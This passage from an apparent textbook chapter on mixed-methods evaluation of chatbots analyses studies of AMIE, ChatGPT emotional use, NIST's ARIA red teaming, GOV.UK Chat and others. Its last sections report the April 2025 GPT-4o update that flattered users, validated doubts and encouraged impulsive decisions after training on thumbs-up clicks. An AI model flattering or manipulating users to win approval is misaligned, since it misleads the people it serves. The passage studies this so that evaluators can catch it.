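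The comparison may also have favoured the AI because the human interviewers were trained but not experts, and they couldn't use tone of voice or build trust face to face in a text chat. But the AI was a small model with about 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might ask better questions.

Other research suggests that the losses depend on the subject. In *MimiTalk* (2025), people were franker with an AI about sensitive matters such as academic integrity, but their answers were more uniform and possibly had less emotional depth. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, considers them most useful when follow-up questions and emotions are not central, or when people might change their answers to look good to a human interviewer. Finding out why tenants abandon a housing chatbot requires good follow-up questions, so it is a harder task for an AI interviewer.

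Anthropic's participants knew that an AI was asking them about their use of AI, which could have led them to make that use sound better or more collaborative than it was. Almost all of them (97.6%) rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or higher out of 7, but people can enjoy an interview that misses something important. Claude also helped to analyse the transcripts, so if it tends to overlook a certain kind of complaint, it might neither ask about it nor notice it in the answers.

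Anthropic published the transcripts with the participants' consent, so human analysts can check for such gaps by coding a sample themselves. But publication also created a privacy risk. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) found that 24 of the 125 scientists had mentioned a publication, and used a language model to identify it in six of those cases. In several instances, the scientist had given the identifying details in response to the AI interviewer's follow-up questions.

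## Systems evaluated by several methods in parallel

The disagreement between Anthropic's interviews and its usage data is hard to explain, partly because the two came from different people. Researchers can avoid this problem by applying several methods to the same conversations. At one Boston clinic, researchers collected the opinions of patients, clinicians and outside physicians on the same 98 cases.

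### A diagnostic chatbot in a Boston clinic

AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is Google's experimental chatbot for medical conversations. Earlier studies tested it with actors playing patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried it with 100 real patients who had booked an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic. They used a version of the convergent design:

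- **Supervised chat.** Up to five days before the appointment, the patient described the problem to AMIE by text. AMIE asked questions and suggested possible diagnoses. A physician watched through screen sharing and could stop the chat, for example if it might cause harm. Afterwards the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.
- **Surveys.** Patients answered questions before the chat, after the talk with the supervisor, and after the appointment. The clinician who saw them received the transcript and a summary beforehand and filled in a survey afterwards.
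- **Interviews.** The researchers interviewed 20 patients, ten clinicians and five of the seven supervisors.
- **Expert ratings.** Three physicians from a panel of eight rated each conversation. They also rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plan against the clinician's, without knowing which was which. The researchers used the median of the three ratings.
- **Chart review.** Eight weeks after the appointment, three other physicians read the patient's medical record to establish the final diagnosis.

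Two patients missed their appointments, so most results cover 98 cases.

### The AMIE results in a joint display

A joint display is a table that sets the findings of different methods side by side, usually with one row for each question. A dash means that a method produced little or no evidence on the question. Researchers call this silence, as opposed to dissonance, where two methods' findings conflict.

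| Question | Surveys | Interviews | Expert ratings | Live supervision | Chart review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the conversation safe? | Patients mostly rated AMIE's care for their welfare favourably | Supervisors worried that it might encourage health anxiety | Top rating for patient welfare in 96 of 98 cases | No chats stopped; supervisors made remarks in three | — |
| Did AMIE respond well to the patient? | Mostly favourable, but lower than the experts' ratings | Patients felt understood | Top rating for empathy in 92 of 98 cases | — | — |
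| Did patients trust it? | Fewer than half found it honest or expected confidentiality | Patients wanted to know what happened to their data | — | — | — |
| Did it find the right diagnosis? | — | Supervisors generally agreed with its view of the case | No significant difference from the clinicians | — | In AMIE's list in 90% of cases, in first place in 56% |
| Was its treatment plan practical? | — | — | Less practical and less cost-effective than the clinicians' plans | — | — |
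| Did it help the clinicians? | Helpful in 33 of 44 cases | Less time collecting information, but some had to prepare twice | — | — | — |

The methods agree that the conversations mostly went well, but the safety result is weaker than it sounds because 100 conversations are too few to rule out a rare danger. If 3% of all conversations needed to be stopped, 100 in a row without a stop would still happen about one time in 20. The study also excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. One of the three remarks was a correction, because AMIE had described a past operation as still to come.

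Neither patients nor clinicians noticed the weakness in AMIE's treatment plans, and only the expert ratings revealed it. The next table shows how many of the 98 cases received the top rating.

| Quality | AMIE | Clinicians | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses | 59 | 66 | No |
| Appropriateness of the plan | 64 | 74 | No |
| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | 66 | 86 | Yes |
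| Practicality of the plan | 73 | 91 | Yes |
| Safety of the plan | 86 | 87 | No |

The clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, but AMIE could not. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this lack of information led AMIE to consider more diagnoses, which made its plans less practical.

The lack of a significant difference in the other rows doesn't prove that AMIE and the clinicians were equally good. The clinicians received ten more top ratings for appropriateness, and a larger study might have found that difference significant.

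The diagnoses being compared were also not independent. Clinicians had AMIE's transcript, including its list of diagnoses, before they saw the patient, although some didn't read it. Campbell and Fiske had the same problem with the staff who saw other people's ratings before giving their own. The researchers would have had to withhold the transcript from some clinicians to find out how well clinicians diagnose without AMIE.

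The chart review has a related weakness. In 52 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it depended on the judgement of a clinician or specialist. If AMIE's list influenced the clinician whose diagnosis was recorded, the two would be more likely to match, and the review would overstate AMIE's accuracy. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in these cases than in the 46 that a test confirmed, which is consistent with such an influence, but chance could explain the difference.

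The experts may also have recognised AMIE's work, although the researchers tried to prevent this by cutting both lists of diagnoses to the same length and having a language model rewrite the plans in a standard format. The experts offered a guess about the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases. About 70% of their guesses were therefore right, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Brodeur and colleagues nevertheless treat the 59%, which counts cases without a guess, as a sign that the blinding worked.

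### Why the experts' ratings were higher than the patients'

Patients and experts both rated how well AMIE addressed concerns, checked understanding, showed empathy and looked after the patient's welfare. The experts' ratings were higher on all four.

Brodeur and colleagues point to research on ordinary medical consultations that finds little correlation between patients' and physicians' views. It is therefore unsurprising that the two groups disagree about particular conversations, but the research doesn't explain why the experts were more generous overall.

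Part of the gap could come from taking the median of three experts' ratings, which is a top rating whenever at least two of them give one. If each expert independently gave the top rating to 80% of conversations, the median would be the top rating in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 90%. Patients' ratings were counted individually, so equally generous patients would have given the top rating to only 80%. Comparing the patients' ratings with the experts' individual ratings would remove this effect.

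The experts may also have been lenient. All eight are among the paper's authors, and they knew from the rubric that they were rating an AI. They had no conversations between patients and clinicians to compare with AMIE's, whereas patients could compare AMIE with the doctors they had seen.

Third, the two groups may have judged different things. A physician can see from the transcript that AMIE acknowledged a worry, but only the patient knows whether the reply was reassuring. The patients also answered after talking to the supervisor, who may have raised their opinion of the whole session or pointed out mistakes they had missed.

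This is hard to test by checking whether the experts also gave lower ratings to the conversations that patients rated lowest, because the experts gave 92 of the 98 conversations the top rating for empathy, leaving almost no variation to compare. Having the experts mark particular failures, as in ABC-Eval, might have distinguished the conversations better.

In the surveys, patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat and were still better after the appointment, yet fewer than half considered AMIE honest and trustworthy. These results are compatible because the first measures a change and the second a level. Most of the patients who didn't rate AMIE as trustworthy gave a neutral answer rather than a negative one. In the interviews, patients wanted clearer information about how the system handled their data and what safeguards it had, which helps to explain their hesitation. The expert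 ratings of the conversations did not reflect this concern.

### Who took part in the AMIE study and what changed midway

The 100 completed chats correspond to about 7% of the 1,452 urgent appointments the clinic scheduled during the study. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and had to have English as their main language. Half were under 50, while more than half of the clinic's urgent appointments were for people over 60. People who dislike chatbots were probably less likely to volunteer, even for the $25 to $50 that the researchers paid. About 90% of participants completed each patient survey, but that doesn't correct for differences between the volunteers and the clinic's other patients.

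The clinicians' answers are less complete. They returned surveys for 60 of the 98 appointments (61%), and in 16 of those they said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's material. They found it helpful in 33 of the remaining 44, which is where the 75% comes from, but those 33 make up 34% of all 98 appointments. Even if all 38 missing surveys had been positive, the figure would be 72%. The 34% is low partly because staff had to email the transcripts by hand, so it doesn't show that the material was unhelpful to those who read it.

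The interviews don't fill this gap because the researchers chose the ten clinicians who had seen the most patients in the study, so no one with little experience of AMIE was interviewed. The ten clinicians did explain what they meant by "helpful". They compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and said they could spend the appointment checking information instead of collecting it.

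After 50 chats, AMIE had become so slow that the researchers replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main results combine chats from both versions. AMIE could, for example, have found the right diagnosis in 46 of 49 cases with Pro and 42 of 49 with Flash. Its combined accuracy would then be the reported 90%, but its accuracy with Flash would be 86%. Even separate results wouldn't show whether the change of model had affected accuracy, because the margin of error around that 8-point drop would be about 12 points. The change also makes the methods harder to compare if, for example, most of the interviewees used the same version.

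Finally, the study had no control group. Every patient talked to AMIE with a physician supervising and answered the same questions about AI three times. The improvement in attitudes could therefore come from the chatbot, the attention patients received, or a wish to please the researchers. Clinicians might also have felt better prepared if patients had filled in a detailed form instead. Randomly assigning some patients to the form would solve this problem, whereas adding more surveys and interviews wouldn't.

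### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied how people use ChatGPT for emotional purposes in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). Their three main sources were automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations, 4,076 survey responses, and a 28-day randomized trial that 981 people completed.

For the automated analysis, a language model answered questions about each conversation, such as whether ChatGPT called the user by a pet name or whether the user sought support. The researchers never read these conversations, which protected users' privacy but meant that the researchers could not check the model's labels. They had tested the labeling only on a small set of internal examples.

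"Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT" compared heavy and ordinary users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Heavy users had been among the 1,000 most active on at least one day, and ordinary users were a random sample. The two groups gave similar answers in the survey. Heavy users were only slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, and few people in either group did. In the automated analysis, however, heavy users had more emotional signals of every kind, and more than twice as many of some, including pet names.

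The two results look further apart than they are because researchers report them differently. The survey results are averages on a scale from −2 to 2, while "twice as many" is a ratio. If pet names appeared in 1% of ordinary users' conversations and 2% of heavy users', the heavy users' rate would be double, but 98% of their conversations would still contain none.

Reporting only survey averages also hides small groups, including the people the researchers most wanted to find. Among about 6,000 heavy users who mainly spoke English, most showed a given signal in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all, while a few showed it in more than half. If 5% of heavy users rated ChatGPT two points higher as a friend than ordinary users did, and the rest answered as ordinary users did, the heavy users' average would be only 0.1 points higher than that of ordinary users.

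The survey also reached a different set of users. It was optional and appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. The survey questions covered ChatGPT in general, while the classifiers analysed only spoken conversations.

To remove some of these differences, Phang and colleagues linked the two sources for about 400 people. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend also tended to have more emotional signals in their conversations. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect what they should, since the survey answers didn't depend on a language model's reading of the text. But the comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show that a classifier can identify which individuals see ChatGPT as a friend.

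### What the 28-day trial added

In the trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT with text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal topics, practical topics or a free choice, and asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

The trial changed the interpretation of the usage data on voice. In a separate set of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most emotional signals were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. But when the researchers decided who used voice, they found no clear evidence that talking aloud makes people more emotional, although the usage data alone could easily give that impression. ChatGPT's messages in the trial even contained emotional signals more often in text than in either voice. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

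The trial also measured ChatGPT's emotional signals separately from the user's. The engaging voice produced more emotional signals from ChatGPT than the neutral one did, but users didn't clearly respond with more of their own. A classifier that gave each conversation a single score for emotional content would not have shown this difference.

Heavy use was associated with signs of emotional dependence in both the platform data and the trial. This agreement does not establish that heavy use causes dependence. The researchers assigned the type of voice and the topic but not how long people talked beyond the minimum, so the trial's evidence on time spent is observational, like the platform data. People may become more dependent because they use ChatGPT a lot, or use it a lot because they are becoming dependent or because something else in their lives has changed.

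Time spent using ChatGPT correlated only modestly (−0.22) with the change in how much people socialised, and accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. On average, participants became less lonely and socialised less over the four weeks. The study can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because it had no group without a chatbot.

Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study. If people who disliked their assigned voice were more likely to leave, the remaining participants would make that voice look better than it was. The platform data don't have this weakness, since users chose their own voice and didn't have to complete a study.

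### NIST's three levels of testing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried a different combination in a pilot called ARIA. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out three levels of testing. Model testing uses fixed prompts to check what an application can do. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they normally would.

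*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation of seven applications submitted by five organisations. The tasks were to plan a trip, plan a meal, or discuss a television series without giving away the plot. Annotators assessed the conversations, and participants in red teaming or field testing filled in questionnaires. The table shows the scores NIST (2025) published for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk.

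| Test and judge | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns because the applications had different tasks. The scores within each column show how much an application's result depends on the test. The travel planner got its best score on the fixed prompts, while the meal planner got its worst score on them.

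The meal planner's fixed prompts were all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. They added one demand after another, including a nut allergy, a guest with coeliac disease and a request for food that was "the more raw, the better". Field testers planned their own meals. On one risk question that annotators answered for all three levels, the meal planner scored 9.00 in model testing, 3.15 in red teaming and 1.88 in field testing.

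A developer who ran only the field test would have little reason to worry about the meal planner, while one who ran only the fixed prompts might withdraw it. The field test is closer to ordinary use, but a small one is unlikely to include many people with dangerous allergies. The fixed prompts cover such cases but can't show how often they occur. Eight prompts on a single menu are also a narrow basis for a score.

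The television guide is the only one of the three that testers rated worse than annotators did in the field test. The reason appears in the questionnaire, where testers gave it the best possible score for not revealing spoilers but put its helpfulness and completeness in the middle of the scale. It may have avoided spoilers by saying too little. The annotators' moderate score of 3.26 for rule violations fits this explanation, because NIST counts withholding permitted information as a violation. But NIST also counts revealing a spoiler as a violation, and a tester who hasn't watched an episode may not recognise one, so the score alone can't show which happened.

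These results are best read as a trial of the method. *Branching Out* (2025), a paper on the same scoring system, reports that 19 people took part in the field tests. It does not rank the models, because the scores don't yet include a measure of uncertainty.

### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using guidance on the UK government's website. In its first pilot, in 2023, users and experts disagreed about the quality of its answers. Of 157 people who answered a survey, nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Experts who checked a sample of answers concluded that they weren't accurate enough for a government site, and found a few that contained made-up information. These results are from the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024).

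The researchers found that some users dismissed the risk of mistakes in the experimental chatbot because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Both methods were needed to show how serious the problem was, because the expert check found the errors and the research with users showed why people might act on them.

The team then ran two public pilots. More than 10,000 people used a web version, and 641 used a version in the GOV.UK app. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy has risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. User ratings hardly changed. In the app pilot, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied.

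The survey is too small to show that users don't notice accuracy. With only 45 responses, the 73% figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The difference between 70% and 73% has a margin of about 15 points, so the true change could be a substantial improvement or a decline. The two surveys also reached different people using different versions.

Slower replies may have offset some of the benefit of better answers. The Government Digital Service says newer models were more capable but slower, and that an answer took 10.7 seconds on average. In a separate study with 144 participants, satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster replies. On its own, a user survey in the pilot would have combined the effects of speed and accuracy, and an accuracy check would not have measured speed.

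Assessors count an answer towards the 90% accuracy figure only if it meets all the standards for published government content, so a correct but incomplete answer fails even though a user may find it useful. However, the chatbot answers only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% covers only the answers it gives, about 79% of these questions receive an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). The 90% also isn't a purely human check on the automated scores, because it comes from a mixture of expert review and automated tools. According to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), these tools include model judges.

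Other methods revealed problems that accuracy scores and satisfaction ratings could not. People sometimes phrased questions in ways that left the chatbot unable to answer, so the team taught it to ask for clarification. Some people also wanted an adviser who could see their personal records, a need that an accurate summary of the general rules doesn't meet.

Users said that the GOV.UK chatbot saved them time, but whether it did depends on what they would otherwise have used. *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports that the chatbot was faster and easier than browsing the website but comparable to using the site's search. Asking users only whether the chatbot is useful wouldn't reveal this difference.

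Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) reports that after the chatbot's soft launch in March 2026, Dan Neidle, an outside tax specialist, found misleading answers to some tax questions. This is compatible with 90% accuracy across all topics. If a fifth of the questions were about tax and the chatbot got 70% of those right, 95% accuracy on everything else would still bring the average to 90%. A specialist who looks for difficult questions can find errors that are too rare in a general sample to notice, but can't show how common they are. To show that, the operator would need to publish accuracy by topic, especially for tax, which is among the subjects users ask about most.

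### A small study with five experts

*Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev, 2026) reports a test of KICoPro, a chatbot that turns a written description of a business process into a diagram, with five participants. All five worked with such diagrams in the same organisation. They used KICoPro for two weeks, then discussed it for three and a half hours and filled in questionnaires.

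The average usability score was 67.2 out of 100, just below the benchmark of 68 for chatbots. Trust averaged 48.8%, well below the suggested minimum of 60%. Lauer and colleagues call this a usability–trust gap.

The averages are too uncertain to support precise claims. With five participants, the 95% interval for trust runs from about 36% to 62%, so it includes the suggested minimum. One dissatisfied participant can also change an average considerably. Without the lowest score, 25%, the average rating for diagram quality would have been about 62% instead of 54.4%. The 18-point gap between usability and trust is hard to interpret because the two questionnaires have different questions and scales.

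Individual answers can be more informative than these averages. The mean score for whether people could rely on the chatbot to be correct was 1.8 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.45. With five people, this is possible only if four answered 2 and one answered 1, so nobody was even neutral. Five answers don't show what share of all process modellers would agree, but they are a good reason not to introduce the chatbot in this organisation without checking its work.

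The discussion revealed why trust was low. The chatbot left out parts of the process when descriptions were long, and it sometimes altered other parts of the diagram when participants asked for one change. Participants had learned to enter long descriptions piece by piece, which gave better results but required them to keep track of the whole process themselves. In the questionnaires, they rated the chatbot's ease of use at 4 out of 5 on average, but there was no question that would have revealed this extra work.

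Five participants are enough to establish that such a problem exists, because one clear case is sufficient. A developer can reproduce the fault and fix it without knowing how many users it affects. But the study can't show that a problem is rare or absent, and it provides little evidence about beginners. The participants warned that beginners, who couldn't spot the errors, would need better diagrams.

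The agreement between the methods is less convincing because participants filled in the questionnaires after hearing one another's complaints for several hours. This may have lowered their trust and made their answers more alike. If the five participants had answered individually before the discussion, their answers would have provided a more independent check without extra work.

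## How to work through a disagreement between methods

When two methods lead to different conclusions about a system, an evaluator has to find out why, and often has to decide, before being certain of the answer, whether to release the system. Health researchers have long had the same problem, because they often interview patients alongside a trial or survey. Their procedures need few changes to work for conversational systems.

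### The triangulation protocol

Farmer, Robinson and colleagues (2006), in *Developing and Implementing a Triangulation Protocol for Qualitative Health Research*, noted that many researchers recommended triangulation but few explained how to do it. They wrote a procedure for comparing several sets of qualitative data, which others have since extended to numbers. *Protocol for a process evaluation*, the plan for a study of older people's medication reviews, describes its six steps:

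1. Sort the key findings from each data set by the research question they address.
2. Compare the data sets on each finding and code the result as agreement, partial agreement, silence or dissonance.
3. Review all the codes to judge how far the data sets converge overall.
4. Note what each data set adds that the others lack.
5. Compare the codes that different researchers assigned. The medication study treats 80% agreement as acceptable.
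6. Present the result to the wider team for review.

For each theme, the researchers check whether its meaning and prominence are the same in both data sets, and whether the specific examples match. They code agreement if both match, partial agreement if only one does, and dissonance if neither does. If only one data set covers the theme, they code silence.

*Discrepancies between qualitative and quantitative evaluation of randomised controlled trial results* (Tonkin-Crine, Anthierens and colleagues, 2016) applied the protocol to a trial of two ways to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for coughs. Some doctors received a quick blood test to use in their practice, some received communication training and a booklet for patients, and some received both. The researchers had four data sets: interviews with 62 patients, interviews with 66 doctors, questionnaires from 2,886 patients and questionnaires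 from 346 doctors. They compared each of the six possible pairs of data sets on 39 findings, which made 234 comparisons. They coded 18 as agreement, 32 as partial agreement, 3 as dissonance and 123 as silence. In the other 58, neither data set covered the finding.

Silence was about 40 times as common as dissonance, partly because different researchers had written the questionnaires and interview guides separately. An evaluator who treats the absence of conflict as agreement would badly overstate how much the methods in such a study confirm one another.

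Two of the three conflicts concerned patients' satisfaction. In the questionnaires, satisfaction was lowest among patients who had the blood test, but interviewees in every group of the trial were satisfied. Among patients who could have had the test, 87% of interviewees had it, compared with 38% overall. People with good experiences may also have been more willing to be interviewed. Tonkin-Crine and colleagues relied more on the questionnaires here because they covered many more patients.

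In the remaining conflict, doctors thought the test result helped convince patients that they didn't need antibiotics, while patients said they trusted the doctor's decision with or without a test. Correcting for sampling would not settle this, but patients probably know better than doctors what convinces them.

### Following one finding through several data sets

The protocol starts after researchers have analysed each data set. *Three techniques for integrating data in mixed methods studies* (O'Cathain and colleagues, 2010) describes it along with two techniques that researchers can use during the analysis.

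In "following a thread", researchers take a question that arises in one data set and pursue it in the others. O'Cathain and colleagues give the example of a study by Adamson and colleagues, who interviewed 22 people about when they seek medical help and surveyed 911 people. Interviewees said that responsible people don't waste the health service's time. If that belief guided behaviour, survey respondents who thought that others overused the service should have been less likely to seek help themselves, but they were just as likely as other respondents. The researchers reread the interviews and noticed that interviewees were criticising other patients, not themselves, and that they considered anxiety a good reason to see a doctor. The researchers then returned to the survey and found that anxiety about symptoms did predict seeking help.

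The other technique, a mixed methods matrix, requires both kinds of data on the same cases. Each row is a case, such as one user, and the columns hold that user's ratings, interview themes and usage records. The matrix shows whether the people who complain in interviews are the ones who gave high ratings, while a table of averages might show only that satisfaction is high and that interviewees complain.

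### The welfare-advice trial

Moffatt, White and colleagues (2006), in *Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research*, describe conflicting results from their own pilot study. A welfare rights officer visited people over 60 in Newcastle, checked which benefits they were entitled to and helped them to claim. The researchers randomly assigned 126 people to receive this advice immediately or six months later, and measured their health, mood, social support and finances with standard questionnaires. They also interviewed 25 of the participants, and compared the two sets of results only after analysing both.

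The questionnaires showed almost no effect. The only statistically significant difference between the groups was a small fall in financial vulnerability among those who received the advice. But in the interviews, the 14 people who had gained money described large effects. Their weekly income had risen by 4% to 55%, and they talked about paying bills, buying better food, seeing friends and peace of mind.

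Moffatt and colleagues then followed six lines of inquiry.

| Line of inquiry | What they found |
|---|---|
| Treat the methods as fundamentally different | The questionnaires and interviews asked related but different questions, so the answers didn't have to match |
| Examine the rigour of each method | The trial was too small to detect anything but large effects, and some people's money arrived late |
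| Compare the samples | Interviewees were slightly older and more often had a long-term illness, but their initial health scores were similar |
| Collect more data | Both results held up after 24 months, and all 35 people who had gained something described similar benefits |
| Check whether the service worked as expected | 75 of the 126 people had already received benefits before the study |
| Check whether the outcomes match | The questionnaires didn't cover independence or coping with illness, which interviewees considered important |

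Late payments and unsuccessful claims could have hidden a real effect. Just over 40% of participants gained money, and 14% of those entitled to it had not yet received any at the first follow-up. If the money raised a recipient's score by 5 points, the average for everyone who received advice would have risen by only about 1.7 points (5 × 0.4 × 0.86). But the researchers also compared people who had gained money with those who hadn't, which avoids most of this dilution, and again found no significant difference.

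They concluded that the methods disagreed mainly because they covered different outcomes. Both methods covered physical health, and their findings on it didn't conflict, because interviewees didn't expect money to cure their illnesses and the questionnaires showed no improvement.

Moffatt and colleagues looked harder for reasons the trial might have missed an effect than for reasons the interviews might have exaggerated one. All the interviewees spoke well of the advice, whatever they had gained from it, so gratitude may have influenced their answers. Gratitude is less likely to explain specific accounts of what people bought.

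### Six questions to ask in order

An evaluator can turn these lines of inquiry into questions about a conversational system, each with a check that could answer it. The last question has no counterpart in the welfare study, because developers adjust chatbots to improve their questionnaire scores and nobody had done this to the advice service.

| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Do the methods measure the same construct? | Apply both methods to the same conversations and read the cases where they differ |
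| Do they cover the same people and cases? | Compare who is in each sample, and contact some of those who are missing |
| Do they cover the same period? | Compare the dates, and ask the same users again later |
| Did they test the same version? | Look up the version in the logs, and rerun the earlier test on the current one |
| Are the results precise enough? | Calculate the confidence interval, and see whether both ends lead to the same decision |
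| Could the system have been tuned to one of the measures? | Find out what the developers optimised, and test with a measure they didn't use |

The question about the construct comes first because the later answers matter less if the methods measure different things. That difference may also explain the whole disagreement, as it largely did in Newcastle. The question about precision comes after those about people, period and version because a larger sample of the wrong users makes the estimate more precise without correcting its bias. The evaluator should still go through all six questions, since a disagreement can have several causes.

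### The housing-advice chatbot, resolved

The charity's chatbot scored 92% on its test questions and 4.3 out of 5 in the survey, while interviewees said they gave up on complicated cases and lawyers found that one answer in eight left out a deadline. Sorting these results with the protocol already makes the conflict smaller. The three findings to compare are whether the answers are legally correct, whether tenants are satisfied, and whether the chatbot can handle complicated cases. Comparing each finding across six pairs of methods gives 18 comparisons. The test set and the lawyers partly agree on correctness, and the survey and interviews conflict on satisfaction. Eleven of the other comparisons are silences, where only one method covers the finding, and in the remaining five neither method does.

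The charity then works through the questions. All the results of its checks are invented.

**Construct.** The charity runs its scoring program on the 80 answers the lawyers read. The program passes 74 of them, including all ten that omit a deadline. Its results match the lawyers' judgments of the legal rules in those ten answers, but it doesn't check for deadlines.

**People and cases.** The logs show that all 150 unfinished conversations were among the 300 that involved more than one legal problem. When the charity asked tenants who left halfway the survey question, those who answered rated the chatbot 2 on average. The interviewees were describing a group that the original survey had missed.

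All four methods were meant to cover the same month, but interviewees might have been remembering older conversations. With the interviewees' permission, the charity looks up the conversations they described and finds that 10 of the 12 took place in that month.

The two methods tested different versions of the chatbot, because the developers shortened its replies after the test-set run but before the lawyers' review. The current version scores 91% on the test set, and the older version omits a deadline in nine of the lawyers' 80 cases, compared with ten for the current version, so the update explains little of the disagreement.

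**Precision.** Even 5%, the low end of the interval around the lawyers' result, is too high when someone can lose their home by missing a deadline, so the charity doesn't need more answers from the lawyers before it acts.

The chatbot scored 92% on the 500 test questions, but its developers had used those questions repeatedly while tuning it. On 200 new questions it scored 85%. The difference of 7 percentage points is larger than its margin of error of about 5.5, so the 92% was partly a result of tuning on the test questions.

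The charity can now act without declaring one method right. It keeps the chatbot running for simple questions, since many tenants would otherwise get no advice. It sends questions about eviction notices and other matters with a deadline to a human adviser until the developers have fixed the omissions, and does the same with cases that involve more than one legal problem. The scoring program now fails any answer that omits the relevant deadline.

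Before the chatbot answers questions about deadlines again, the lawyers will read 150 new answers to such questions. If 2% of such answers still omitted the deadline, the chance of finding no omissions in 150 would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. Finding none would therefore be fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 2%. The satisfaction rating will not be used to decide whether the chatbot can answer these questions again.

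### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to weigh conflicting results before releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the four kinds of review that an update went through:

- Offline evaluations scored the model on test sets covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
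- Internal experts talked to the model at length. OpenAI informally called these tests "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations could block a release, but focused mostly on harm by malicious users.
- A small A/B test compared the new model with the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, direct preferences and usage.

The offline evaluations generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. According to OpenAI, these testers were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, although its researchers were working on related problems. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, and released it because users had responded well.

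OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had together made the model sycophantic, though each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

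Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said that the team had set up an internal chat channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. If the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. The new version won the A/B tests partly because people were more likely to return to it daily, but an overly flattering chatbot could bring people back without being more useful.

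### What the six questions would have shown OpenAI

Asking which construct each method measured would have revealed the main gap. The A/B test measured whether people liked the model, while the expert testers judged how it behaved, so the two results didn't contradict each other. A direct check for sycophancy would have been to give the old and new models conversations in which the user is clearly wrong and count how often each model agrees with the user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

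Differences between the samples probably mattered less. The A/B test used a small number of ordinary users, while the vibe checks used experienced model designers. OpenAI could have shown the designers some of the A/B conversations, with permission, to see whether they disliked replies that users had approved of. That would have separated a difference in judgement from a difference in the conversations each group had.

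A longer test might have revealed harms that take time to develop, such as dependence, but it wasn't needed to detect the flattery, which users noticed within a weekend. A large release exposes a model to far more people and situations than a small test does, so two days of use after the release could reveal more than a longer trial with few users.

Good results for the individual changes were weak evidence about how the changes would work together. OpenAI evaluated the combined model, but it could also have removed one change at a time to see which ones altered the model's behaviour.

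Adding users to the A/B test would have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the model, but the test would still have missed the flattery. The testers' impression that the model was "slightly off" needed more precision, and a blind comparison could have turned it into a measured difference. If testers had read 100 pairs of replies without knowing which model wrote each one, and had picked the new model's reply as more flattering 65 times, the result would have been 65%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

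The question about tuning was the most important one OpenAI could have answered without new data. The company had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, then used the same kind of click as part of the evidence that the model was good. This made high approval likely whether the training had made the replies more useful or only more agreeable.

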